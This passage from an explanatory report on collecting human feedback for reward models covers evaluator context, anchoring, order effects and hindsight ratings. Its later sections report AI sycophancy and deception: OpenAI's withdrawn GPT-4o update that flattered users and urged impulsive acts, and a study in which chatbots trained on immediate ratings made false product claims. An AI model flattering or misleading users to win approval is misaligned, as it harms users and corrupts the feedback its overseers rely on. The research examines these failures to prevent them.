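Showing context only where it is likely to matter would be much cheaper. If software could pick out 200 comments that included 40 of those 50, the cost would fall to

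200 × 10 / 40 = 50 seconds

per changed verdict. Short replies and possible sarcasm would be natural places to start. For the cup robot, the equivalent might be clips in which the robot stops or turns back.

The decision about how much context to show should depend on how much the changed verdicts matter, as well as how many there are. Even if context rarely changes a verdict, it may reveal that a robot stopped to avoid a child, and leaving it out would then teach the robot that stopping for children is bad.

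Context can also give the evaluator information the agent didn't have. A ceiling camera may show a child behind a door whom the robot's own sensors can't detect. An evaluator who sees this view may unfairly blame the robot for not slowing down. To judge the robot's decisions, the evaluator needs to know what information it had at the time. The ceiling view is still useful for judging whether anyone was in danger.

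### When to offer a "can't tell" answer

If the necessary context is unavailable, evaluators need a way to say so, such as the "can't tell" answer that Christiano and colleagues offered. Without it, they have to guess, and the guesses make their useful answers harder to learn from.

Suppose a clip shows what the evaluator needs in 70% of comparisons, and she is right in 90% of those. If she must also answer the rest by tossing a coin, her overall accuracy is

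0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

An answer with 78% accuracy provides about 0.24 bits of information. If the evaluator skips the comparisons she can't judge, each remaining answer provides 0.53 bits, or an average of 0.37 bits per comparison when the skipped ones are included. The same clips therefore provide about 55% more information, if she recognises which comparisons she can't judge.

"Can't tell" answers show when clips are too short, and they can also help a designer compare ways of displaying them. In the basketball study, Hüttner and colleagues let viewers say that they couldn't identify the foul, and viewers did so about 16% of the time. Viewers identified fouls more often in slow motion, so slowing the video helped them see what happened, though it also affected how intentional the fouls seemed.

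Evaluators answer "can't tell" only when they notice that something is missing, so a low number of these answers doesn't prove that they have enough context. The people who read half the arguments about the school felt as well informed as those who read all of them. Someone who saw the robot hand in front of the object would probably have said it was grasping the object, since nothing looked wrong.

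In the translation study, one translator never rated two articles equally good at conveying the meaning, while another did so for 15 of 50. Evaluators probably vary as much in how often they choose "can't tell" unless the instructions define it. For the cup robot, the instructions could define "tie" as "I saw what I needed, and the robots did equally well" and "can't tell" as "I would need to see something else".

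Discarding every "can't tell" answer creates another problem if those answers come mainly from one kind of situation. If the door frame often hides the cup, the reward model will learn very little about doorways, where spills are most likely. Showing the evaluator more of those runs is better than dropping them. At the earlier estimates of 5 seconds for a pair of clips and 45 for a pair of full runs, an evaluator who can't judge 15% of the clips needs an average of

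5 + 0.15 × 45 ≈ 12 seconds

An hour is enough for about 300 pairs, compared with 80 if evaluators always watch the full runs.

### Deciding what to add

A designer can start by listing innocent and worrying explanations for what the clip shows. If two explanations would lead to different answers, the evaluator needs whatever tells them apart. Often one sentence or a few extra seconds will do:

| What the evaluator doesn't know | Why it could change her answer | What to add |
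|---|---|---|
| The goal | The robot walks smoothly towards the wrong table | "The cup belongs on the table by the window" |
| The preceding steps | The cup was already half empty when the clip began | The water level at the start, or a few earlier seconds |
| A constraint | The owner has set a low speed limit | A comparison with a robot under the same limit |
| What the agent could detect | Someone approached from behind a closed door | A view of what its sensors picked up |
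| Anything out of view | The hand may be in front of the cup, not around it | A side view or a touch sensor reading |

For a chatbot, the preceding steps are the earlier messages, and the constraint may be an instruction from the company that runs it. It is sensible to show evaluators at least the user's first message. A designer can't show consequences that haven't happened yet, and these cause a separate problem when people judge advice.

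The next steps are:

1. Show the context before the clip and keep it short. If evaluators might skip it, ask a quick question that they can only answer by reading it.
2. Try the query on about 100 pairs, with and without the context. Have the same people judge another 100 pairs twice without any change, because some answers change anyway. When Lyu and colleagues repeated pairs in their ordinary interface, people changed 21% of their answers.
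3. Compare the two rates. With 100 pairs, each has a typical error of about four percentage points, so 25% with added context and 21% without would not be good evidence that the context matters.
4. Look at the changed answers themselves. If most of them concern one situation, such as the robot stopping, show the context for those clips and leave it out elsewhere. Keep it for dangerous situations even if it changes few answers.
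5. Offer "can't tell" whenever a necessary fact might be missing, and ask what the evaluator would need to see. Show her that material if it exists. Otherwise, leave the pair out of training and record which situation it came from, so that someone can move the camera or add a sensor before the next round.

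## Ratings, comparisons and the order of queries

Even with all the context she needs, an evaluator can answer the same query differently depending on what she saw just before it. After ten clumsy robots in a row, she may score the eleventh higher or lower than it deserves. Her judgement can also depend on whether a score is already on the screen and on the kind of answer required, such as a rating of one clip or a choice between two.

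### Anchoring

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number, example or impression on a later judgment. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 on the wheel and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

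People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, with the numbers in ascending order for one group and descending order for the other. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise the result enough. An evaluator who forms a provisional score in the first seconds of a long run could also adjust it too little.

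People are susceptible to anchoring even when they have just seen the behaviour they are judging. In the experiments in *What have I just done?*, anchors shifted people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's behaviour. It is therefore better to ask "How many times did the robot spill?" than "Did the robot spill more or less than ten times?"

One explanation of anchoring, from Tversky and Kahneman, is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early. Imhoff and Barker (2023), in *Connecting the dots*, illustrate this with someone who is estimating the size of a protest and finds anything from 2,000 to 5,000 people plausible. If she hears that the counter-protest had 20 people, she adjusts upwards and stops near 2,000. If she hears that it had 150,000, she adjusts downwards and stops near 5,000.

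Another explanation is selective recall. To decide whether the robot spilled ten times, an evaluator looks for evidence that it did, so the spills come to mind more easily than the stretches without spills. A third possibility, called scale distortion, is that the anchor changes only how people use numbers. After hearing about 150,000 counter-protesters, someone may picture the same crowd as before but feel that "4,000" is too small for it.

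The choice of format depends partly on which explanation is right. If anchors only distort the scale, an evaluator who scores two clips too high can still tell which is better, so asking her to compare them avoids the problem. If anchors change what she remembers, her choice could be wrong too. Imhoff and Barker found that the effect of written numbers levelled off as the numbers became more extreme, which fits insufficient adjustment but doesn't settle the question.

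### Which anchors have weak effects

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If estimates follow a bell curve, there is about a 72% chance that a random person who saw a high anchor would give a higher estimate than a random person who saw a low one. The effect remained large after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

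However, the results varied widely, and about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between studies, not chance. Effects were weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the question, or when people just happened to see it. They were also weaker when people had an incentive to be accurate or some help in resisting the anchor. The 1974 experiment isn't typical in either respect, because random numbers from the wheel of fortune still affected people's answers and payment made no difference.

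The case for anchoring is weakest when the number is incidental, meaning that nobody asks people to consider it. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) distinguishes such numbers from relevant anchors, such as the price of a $5 million car mentioned before people are asked for the price of a BMW. It concludes that incidental anchoring doesn't hold up, and notes that David Shanks and colleagues concluded the same in 2020. A designer therefore has little reason to worry about a frame number in the corner of the video, but should worry about showing people another evaluator's score on the same scale.

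She probably can't solve the problem by hiring people who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found no reliable way to measure an individual's susceptibility.

### Assimilation and contrast

A judgment can shift towards an earlier item, as it does with an anchor, an effect called assimilation. It can also shift away from the earlier item, an effect called contrast, so that an average clip looks good after a bad one.

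Imhoff and Barker found that people's estimates of the number of dots in a pattern can shift away from a comparison or towards it. In their first experiment, people saw two patterns side by side and estimated the number of dots in one. That pattern always had between 490 and 510 dots, and the other had up to 400 more or fewer. The 158 people whose data they analysed gave lower estimates when the neighbouring pattern had more dots, an effect called contrast. In later experiments, which used written numbers, estimates moved towards those numbers instead.

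People's estimates moved away from the pattern they had seen on the previous trial but towards the number they had given for it. By analogy, a terrible run of the cup robot could make the next run look better, while the low score the evaluator gave it could pull her next score down. The two effects may partly cancel, and it's hard to predict which will be stronger.

The direction of the effect also depends on whether people look for similarities or differences. Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, asked participants to grade two students' exams, the first of which was either good or bad. Beforehand, participants did a separate task that led them to focus on similarities, which made assimilation more likely, or on differences, which made contrast more likely. Across three experiments, assimilation was the stronger effect. This fits the selective recall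 explanation, since people who expect two students to be alike look for evidence that they are.

Simply labelling the performers can have the same effect. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* describes an experiment in which judges scored gymnasts in sequence. The scores showed assimilation when the judges believed the gymnasts had the same nationality and contrast when they believed the nationalities differed. An evaluator may therefore score two clips more alike if she knows they come from the same robot than if she thinks they come from competing robots.

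Raters' experience and the setting may also matter. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports that early experiments, mostly with untrained raters who marked only a few essays, found contrast. In one, mediocre essays got higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. The study itself found the opposite effect, assimilation.

People seem to judge search results partly by contrast with earlier ones. In a 2013 study by Scholer and others, summarised in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), people who rated documents for relevance to a search tended to score later documents higher if the earlier ones had been poor. The 2024 study found a similar bias in language models that rated documents in batches, so order can still matter when AI judges replace people.

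### What gymnastics scores show

The best-known evidence from professional judges comes from the 2004 Olympics. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found that gymnasts scored higher when the previous gymnast had scored well. They interpreted this as assimilation, but the gymnasts didn't compete in random order. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, note that coaches often send out their gymnasts in order of talent, with the best last. Neighbouring gymnasts are then similar in ability and would get similar scores even if judges scored each routine independently.

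Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, avoided this problem by using finals in which the organisers drew lots for the order. They analysed execution scores from 1,434 routines at 18 major tournaments between 2009 and 2017. Any effect of the previous gymnast's score on the next was very small. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next changed by −0.013 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.04.

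Joustra and colleagues found that women who performed later scored higher, by 0.044 standard deviations per place, or about 0.3 standard deviations between the first and last of eight finalists. They found no such effect for men. They suggest that women's scores leave more room for opinion because they include artistry, but the women who went later may also have performed better because they knew what score they had to beat.

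Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, found contrast in 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games. Within each round, dives scored higher after a poor dive and lower after a good one. Across all rounds, neighbouring scores seemed to show assimilation, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.29. These scores were similar because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and get lower scores for them.

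This evidence is weaker than the number of scores suggests. In each round, eight pairs of divers compete. The dive after the best one is always worse than the best, and the dive after the worst one is always better. With eight scores in random order, neighbouring scores therefore have an average correlation of about

−1 / (8 − 1) ≈ −0.14

even if judges completely ignore the previous dive. The pairs also kept the same order in every round, so a chance arrangement of strong and weak pairs would repeat itself. A designer who looks for contrast in her own data should shuffle the scores within each batch many times and check whether the real correlation is more negative than the shuffled ones.

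These studies give no reason to expect the previous item to have a large effect on trained judges with strict criteria. In the controlled experiments, it did affect ordinary people's judgments, but the direction of the effect changed with the task, so subtracting a fixed correction from evaluators' scores wouldn't work.

### Cautious scores at the start

Judges also tend to avoid very high and very low scores early in a series, and Unkelbach and Memmert point to data on this from song contests, figure skating and laboratory experiments. A judge who gives the first performer a 10 has no higher score left if the second is better, so she gives middling scores until she knows how much the performances vary.

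In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, 41 people judged the same gymnastics performance. Expecting no further performances made people give extreme scores more often than expecting a series did. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Cautious early scores are a problem for a reward model if early clips differ from late ones. Suppose an evaluator gives the cup robot's first spills 4 out of 10 and, an hour later, gives equally bad spills 1. If most of the early clips came from an older version of the robot, that version will seem better than it was.

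### First impressions of an AI system

Order can also affect what people think of the system as a whole. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), participants checked whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, using a tool that searched cooking videos for actions such as washing a carrot. Everyone checked the same rules, but one group started with rules about actions the tool recognised well, and the other with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

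People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated what the tool could do. Seeing failures early may therefore be safer for someone checking an AI system's work, but it could lead someone rating its quality to give scores that are too low.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, found much smaller effects in a task closer to labelling. Across two experiments, 713 people saw blurred photographs with a box that a fictitious model had supposedly drawn around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 photographs, and the model was right 60% of the time overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second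 for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third.

The order had a small effect on how closely people's answers matched the model's. Its effects on their accuracy were small and inconsistent, and it did not affect how accurate or trustworthy they thought the model was. In a second experiment, which spread the change over two sessions, the order did not affect agreement with the model.

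The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Nourani and colleagues' participants chose which videos to open and couldn't correct the tool, so a good first impression could stop them from checking. Pesenti and colleagues' participants had to check every box and could see the face for themselves. First impressions probably matter most when evaluators can accept the system's work without looking at it closely.

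### Scores that change during a session

Evaluators' standards can also change as they watch an AI system learn, as they did with MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for similar changes in data from 50 people who had scored AI agents live in three video games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person watched for five or ten minutes per game and rated the agent continuously on a scale from −1 to 1.

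Ji and Chen used software to find moments that looked alike, and most evaluators didn't consistently give them similar scores. Ji and Chen then looked more closely at one evaluator's data and found pairs of nearly identical moments, at least 100 time steps apart, with very different scores. They suggest that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal.

Some of these differences may be justified. Each moment consisted of three images and the agent's actions, which didn't show whether the agent had already searched that part of the map. Walking into an empty room is reasonable the first time and wasteful the fifth, so a lower score for the fifth visit isn't necessarily inconsistent.

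An invented example shows how changing standards can mislead a reward model. An evaluator becomes stricter with the cup robot over a session:

| | Score for a steady walk | Score for a sloppy walk |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Late in the session | 0.1 | −0.3 |

She always scores the steady walk 0.4 higher. But the robot is learning, so 90% of the early clips are sloppy and 90% of the late ones are steady. If she scores equally many clips early and late, the averages are

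steady: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

sloppy: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.15

A model that learns to predict her scores would conclude that she likes both equally.

Ji and Chen addressed this by comparing only scores that an evaluator gave close together. Their software took ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, and compared all 45 possible pairs. For each pair, it recorded a preference for the moment with the higher score, or a tie if the scores differed by less than 5% of the range. In the example, every clear preference between a steady and a sloppy walk would then favour the steady one.

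They trained agents further on the resulting reward models and compared them with agents whose reward models were trained to predict the raw scores. For the 15 evaluators with the best results on cognitive tests, the preferences led to significantly better play in all three games. With all 50 evaluators included, the preferences led to slightly worse play in the treasure hunt. Converting scores to preferences can correct for an evaluator's shifting standard, but not for inattention.

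Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model for each evaluator and had all 50 models vote on every pair. This gave the best results for both groups of evaluators. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on expert-designed rewards. Recording the size of the majority worked better than recording only which side won.

The preferences in this study came from scores, and nobody compared two clips directly. The results therefore show that scores are more useful when compared with neighbouring scores than as absolute values, but not that people judge better when they choose between clips.

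### How comparison changes what people value

Asking people to compare two things can reverse their preference. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw only one dictionary, and others saw both:

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
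|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation was that some qualities are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When people see both dictionaries together, they can tell that one has twice as many entries, which matters more than the cover to someone who wants to look things up.

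Comparison can help with feedback queries in the same way. Suppose one cup robot delivers 210 ml of water quietly and another delivers 240 ml with a squeaking wheel. An evaluator who sees only one run may not know whether 210 ml is good, so she judges mainly by the noise. If she sees both, she can tell that the quiet robot lost more water.

But comparison can make trivial differences seem important. If two robots take 36 and 38 seconds to do a task, the difference is obvious when they are seen side by side and may decide the answer, although someone who owned only one of them would never notice it. The same could happen with two chatbot replies if one includes an extra detail that the user doesn't need. A designer who wants to know how satisfied users will be with a single reply should also collect some ratings of replies shown on their own.

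Contrast between two clips shown together is less of a problem for choices than for ratings. If a bad run makes the good run beside it look even better, the evaluator still chooses the good run, but her two ratings will be too far apart.

The table summarises how several errors affect each format. Its entries follow from how the formats work, except where the experiments above tested them.

| Source of error | Effect on single ratings | Effect on choices between two clips |
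|---|---|---|
| Standards change during the session | Similar clips get different scores | Small, because she judges both clips by the same standard |
| One evaluator is stricter than another | Their scores aren't comparable | None |
| An important quality is hard to judge alone | She may ignore it | She can see the difference |
| A visible difference is trivial | Little | It may decide the answer |
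| Both clips are bad | Low scores show it | The answer hides it |
| She favours one side of the screen | None | It can decide close pairs |

The wording of a numerical question also affects the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values that quantities had a 10% or 90% chance of exceeding, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. They then gave the median answers to a second group and asked for the odds. The second group should have said about 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, perhaps because they started from even odds. If a confidence slider starts at 50%, evaluators may leave it too close to the middle.

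### Left and right, first and second

A comparison always puts one option on the left or shows it first. Kramer mentions studies in which contestants who performed first or last got better evaluations, as did wines at the start or end of a tasting. Order can also affect AI judges. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and others showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar chatbot replies in both orders, and it gave the same verdict both times on only 65% of them.

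A preference for one side can be added to the Bradley-Terry formula. Write g for the gap between the total scores of clips A and B, and b for the advantage of being on the left. Then

P(evaluator chooses A when A is on the left) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(g + b))]

P(evaluator chooses A when A is on the right) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(g − b))]

If g is 1 and b is 0.4, an evaluator chooses A 80% of the time when it is on the left and 65% when it is on the right. The average is 72%, close to the 73% expected without a preference for either side. Randomising the sides therefore removes nearly all of the bias from the average, although it makes individual answers less predictable.

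Position bias is most harmful when the arrangement is fixed. If the new version of a robot is always on the left and is just as good as the old one, evaluators with b = 0.4 will choose it 60% of the time, and the designer would conclude that the update had helped.

Showing some pairs again with the sides swapped can reveal whether this is happening. Suppose an evaluator sees 100 pairs twice and picks a different clip the second time in 25 of them. If she chose the clip on the left both times in 18 of these pairs and the clip on the right both times in seven, a preference for the left is the likely cause. Random mistakes alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

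### When a model suggests the answer

Labelling projects can save time by showing evaluators an AI model's answer to accept or correct. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, by Collins, discusses a 2022 study by Rastogi and others, who suggested that such an answer anchors people and stops them from considering alternatives. In one of their experiments, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class after seeing a model's recommendation. According to Collins, people are typically more accurate with AI help than without it, but they still do worse than the AI alone.

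When the model is usually right and the evaluator is unsure, following the model's suggestion is sensible, so agreement isn't necessarily a bias. Whether following suggestions harms the data depends on which errors remain.

Suppose a model suggests labels for 1,000 clips and gets 100 of them wrong. Evaluators working alone would be wrong on 10% of all clips. With suggestions, they are wrong on only 2% of the clips that the model got right, but they accept 40% of its errors:

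| | Errors where the model was right (900 clips) | Errors where the model was wrong (100 clips) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| With suggestions | 18 | 40 | 58 |

Suggestions reduce the total number of errors by 42%, but they quadruple the errors on clips the model got wrong, and all of those errors repeat the model's mistakes. If the labels are meant to correct that model, or a reward model with the same weaknesses, human answers were most valuable on these clips.

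The recent study by Pesenti and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because participants' corrections were generally good even though the model was wrong on 40% of the photographs in the first experiment. But every participant saw the model's boxes, so the study can't show how well people would have done without them. Checking a box around a face is also much easier than checking whether a coding agent's explanation is true. Nourani and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators are most likely to copy a model's mistakes after it has made a good first impression.

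### A protocol for a labelling session

The evidence for the following steps varies in strength, and most of it comes from tasks other than judging AI systems.

1. **Start with fixed reference clips.** Show every evaluator the same few examples, including a very good run and a very bad one, and show them again after each break. If evaluators give ratings, attach the agreed scores. The experiment on expected series suggests that people hold back extreme scores when they don't know what is coming, and examples of the range should make this less necessary. The examples will act as anchors themselves, but they will be the same anchors for everyone.
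2. **Randomise the order of the queries and the sides.** Use a different order for each evaluator, and mix old and new versions of the system. The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* recommends random order for competitions but warns that the biases remain. Randomising only stops them from consistently favouring the same performer. The gymnastics research shows why this is worth doing: with a non-random order, it is hard to tell a bias from a real difference in ability.
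3. **Repeat some pairs with the sides swapped.** Leave enough time between the two showings that evaluators are unlikely to recognise the pair. Some answers will change anyway, as they did in Lyu and colleagues' study. What matters is whether the changes favour one side.
4. **Ask for an answer before showing any suggestion.** An evaluator can't copy a label she hasn't seen. If she changes her mind after seeing the suggestion, keep both answers. Her first answer may then become an anchor, as people's previous estimates did in the dot experiments, and most people in Gehlbach and colleagues' school experiment stuck to theirs. This step therefore protects independent judgments at the cost of making some errors harder to correct. If it takes too long for every clip, do it for a random sample and compare the error rates.
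5. **Schedule breaks.** Kramer cites evidence that longer intervals between ratings may weaken assimilation, and The Conversation also recommends more time between performances. Neither gives an ideal length. A pause after every five-second query would use up too much of the session, so it is more practical to take a few longer breaks and check whether answers to repeated pairs become less consistent just before them.

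In an hour, a designer could spend five minutes on reference clips, take two five-minute breaks, and review the reference clips for one minute after each break. At five seconds per comparison, the remaining 43 minutes allow 516 comparisons. If 50 of them are swapped repeats, she gets answers on 466 different pairs, about a third fewer than the 720 she could collect without these precautions.

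## Judging a reply before its consequences are known

The precautions in the last section help an evaluator judge something that has already happened, but people who rate a chatbot's advice often have to do so before its consequences are known. Suppose a user asks which television to buy and gives the answer a thumbs-up before she has bought the television or seen its picture. The reply is a snapshot that leaves out what matters most to her, which is how the advice turns out. Her rating is therefore a forecast, and the reply itself influenced it.

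This makes little difference for a joke, which she can judge at once. It matters for advice about purchases, health, work or relationships.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

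In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the later post, it explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

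OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One pre-release test had the same weakness as the new training signal. If people like flattery when they first read it, they will like it in a test as well as in training. In this test, a small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations of behaviour also looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later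 called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behaviour problems even if users' ratings are good. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers. In its first post, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily but didn't explain how it would measure this.

### Feedback after the result

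Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens if evaluators learn the result before they give feedback. In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper chooses between three products, but only the chatbot can see their features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores

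price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

so someone who pays $500 when a suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8.

An invented case shows how immediate ratings can reward a false claim. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. A dishonest one tells her that the cheapest television has it. If she is 90% sure that this is true, she expects a score of

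0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

and rates the dishonest chatbot higher. Her real score is −1, which she discovers only when the television arrives.

Liang and colleagues simulated purchases instead of waiting for real deliveries. A language model played the shopper and decided what to buy, and a simulation then showed whether the product met the requirement. After seeing this result, an evaluator compared two chatbots' service. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve the result by making the shopper more optimistic. According to their analysis, this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

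All the feedback in training came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model acted as shopper, evaluator and simulator, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Training the chatbot on immediate feedback raised its satisfaction ratings but pushed the shopper's real score below zero, whereas training it on hindsight feedback raised both. Results were similar in two other tasks, choosing restaurants and choosing online courses.

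Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each version. Participants rated the service once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret in the everyday sense.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
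|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Most chatbots collect the kind of rating shown in the first row, and you could not tell from it that one version was much worse. Among people who used the version trained on immediate feedback, early satisfaction was not significantly related to their real score.

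The experiment was simpler than real shopping because the researchers gave participants their requirement and had them choose from a few questions with prepared answers. People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a purchase would not have found out. This kind of hindsight feedback can therefore miss overly cautious advice.

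### Whole conversations and later results

Another possible remedy is to have people rate whole conversations, which can reveal patterns that no single reply shows. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify conversations with the chatbot Claude. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were dating, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and apparently sent the chatbot's words with few changes. Each draft may be a good answer to the question, so a rater would need to see the whole conversation to notice that the user has stopped writing their own messages.

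But a user who rates a conversation before living with its consequences is still predicting them. Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, or to let the chatbot make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, although the ratings applied to the conversation as a whole.

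Approval was well below average in chats showing that the user had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values. Some users had sent a message it drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers' software often identified such cases by users' expressions of regret. However, hindsight doesn't help users who never realise that the advice was bad. Approval was above average among people who had adopted false beliefs, some of whom had acted on them.

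These data are also observational, so they can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Users' approval doesn't carry over directly to a trained system either. When Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it neither substantially encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour on 360 prompts designed to provoke it.

In a longer study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's right after the conversation, but there was no clear difference at the follow-up.

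An immediate measure would therefore have made the advice look worse than it did later, perhaps because talking about problems is unpleasant. Early judgments can err in either direction. They also measure different things. People who said at the time that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so, but once the researchers accounted for intention, people's ratings of how valuable the advice was to them didn't predict whether they followed it.

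Asking people later whether the advice helped can also be misleading. Those who followed it rated its effect on their feelings roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, but the difference was the same among people who had only talked about hobbies. People who follow advice may simply be more motivated, or more inclined to say it worked.

A comparison group helps to separate the effect of the advice from changes that would have happened anyway. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot after a breakup scored 9.8 points lower on a distress scale a month later, while the control group's scores fell by 7.3 points. Without the control group, a designer might credit the chatbot with the whole improvement. Only about 2.6 points seem to be due to it, though that benefit was still present after a month.

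Opinions of the chatbot also change with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than its access to personal information about them did. A rating from the first day may therefore not match one from the fifth. The researchers also cite experiments by Myra Cheng and others in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in a conflict. Cheng worries that such advice lets people avoid friction that can be good for a relationship (Stanford University, 2026). A user who feels better after the reply has no reason to mention this drawback in her rating.

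None of these studies had the same people rate each reply, then the conversation, and then the result weeks later. The studies give good reason to doubt immediate ratings of advice, but they don't show how often people would later reverse those ratings.

### When good advice turns out badly

The main objection to showing evaluators the result is that they may penalise people for bad luck. A doctor can recommend the right operation and still lose the patient. This tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of whether the decision was sensible, is called outcome bias.

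Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed in five experiments that people rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

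Real doctors might know more than the students did, so another experiment used gambles in which nothing was hidden. Forty students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth

0.8 × $300 = $240

on average. Students rated the quality of his thinking from −30 to 30. If he gambled and won, he got 7.5, and if he gambled and lost, he got −6.5. Even the option he turned down affected the ratings. When he took the $200, he got 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Showing evaluators how the rejected advice would have turned out may therefore add a second source of bias.

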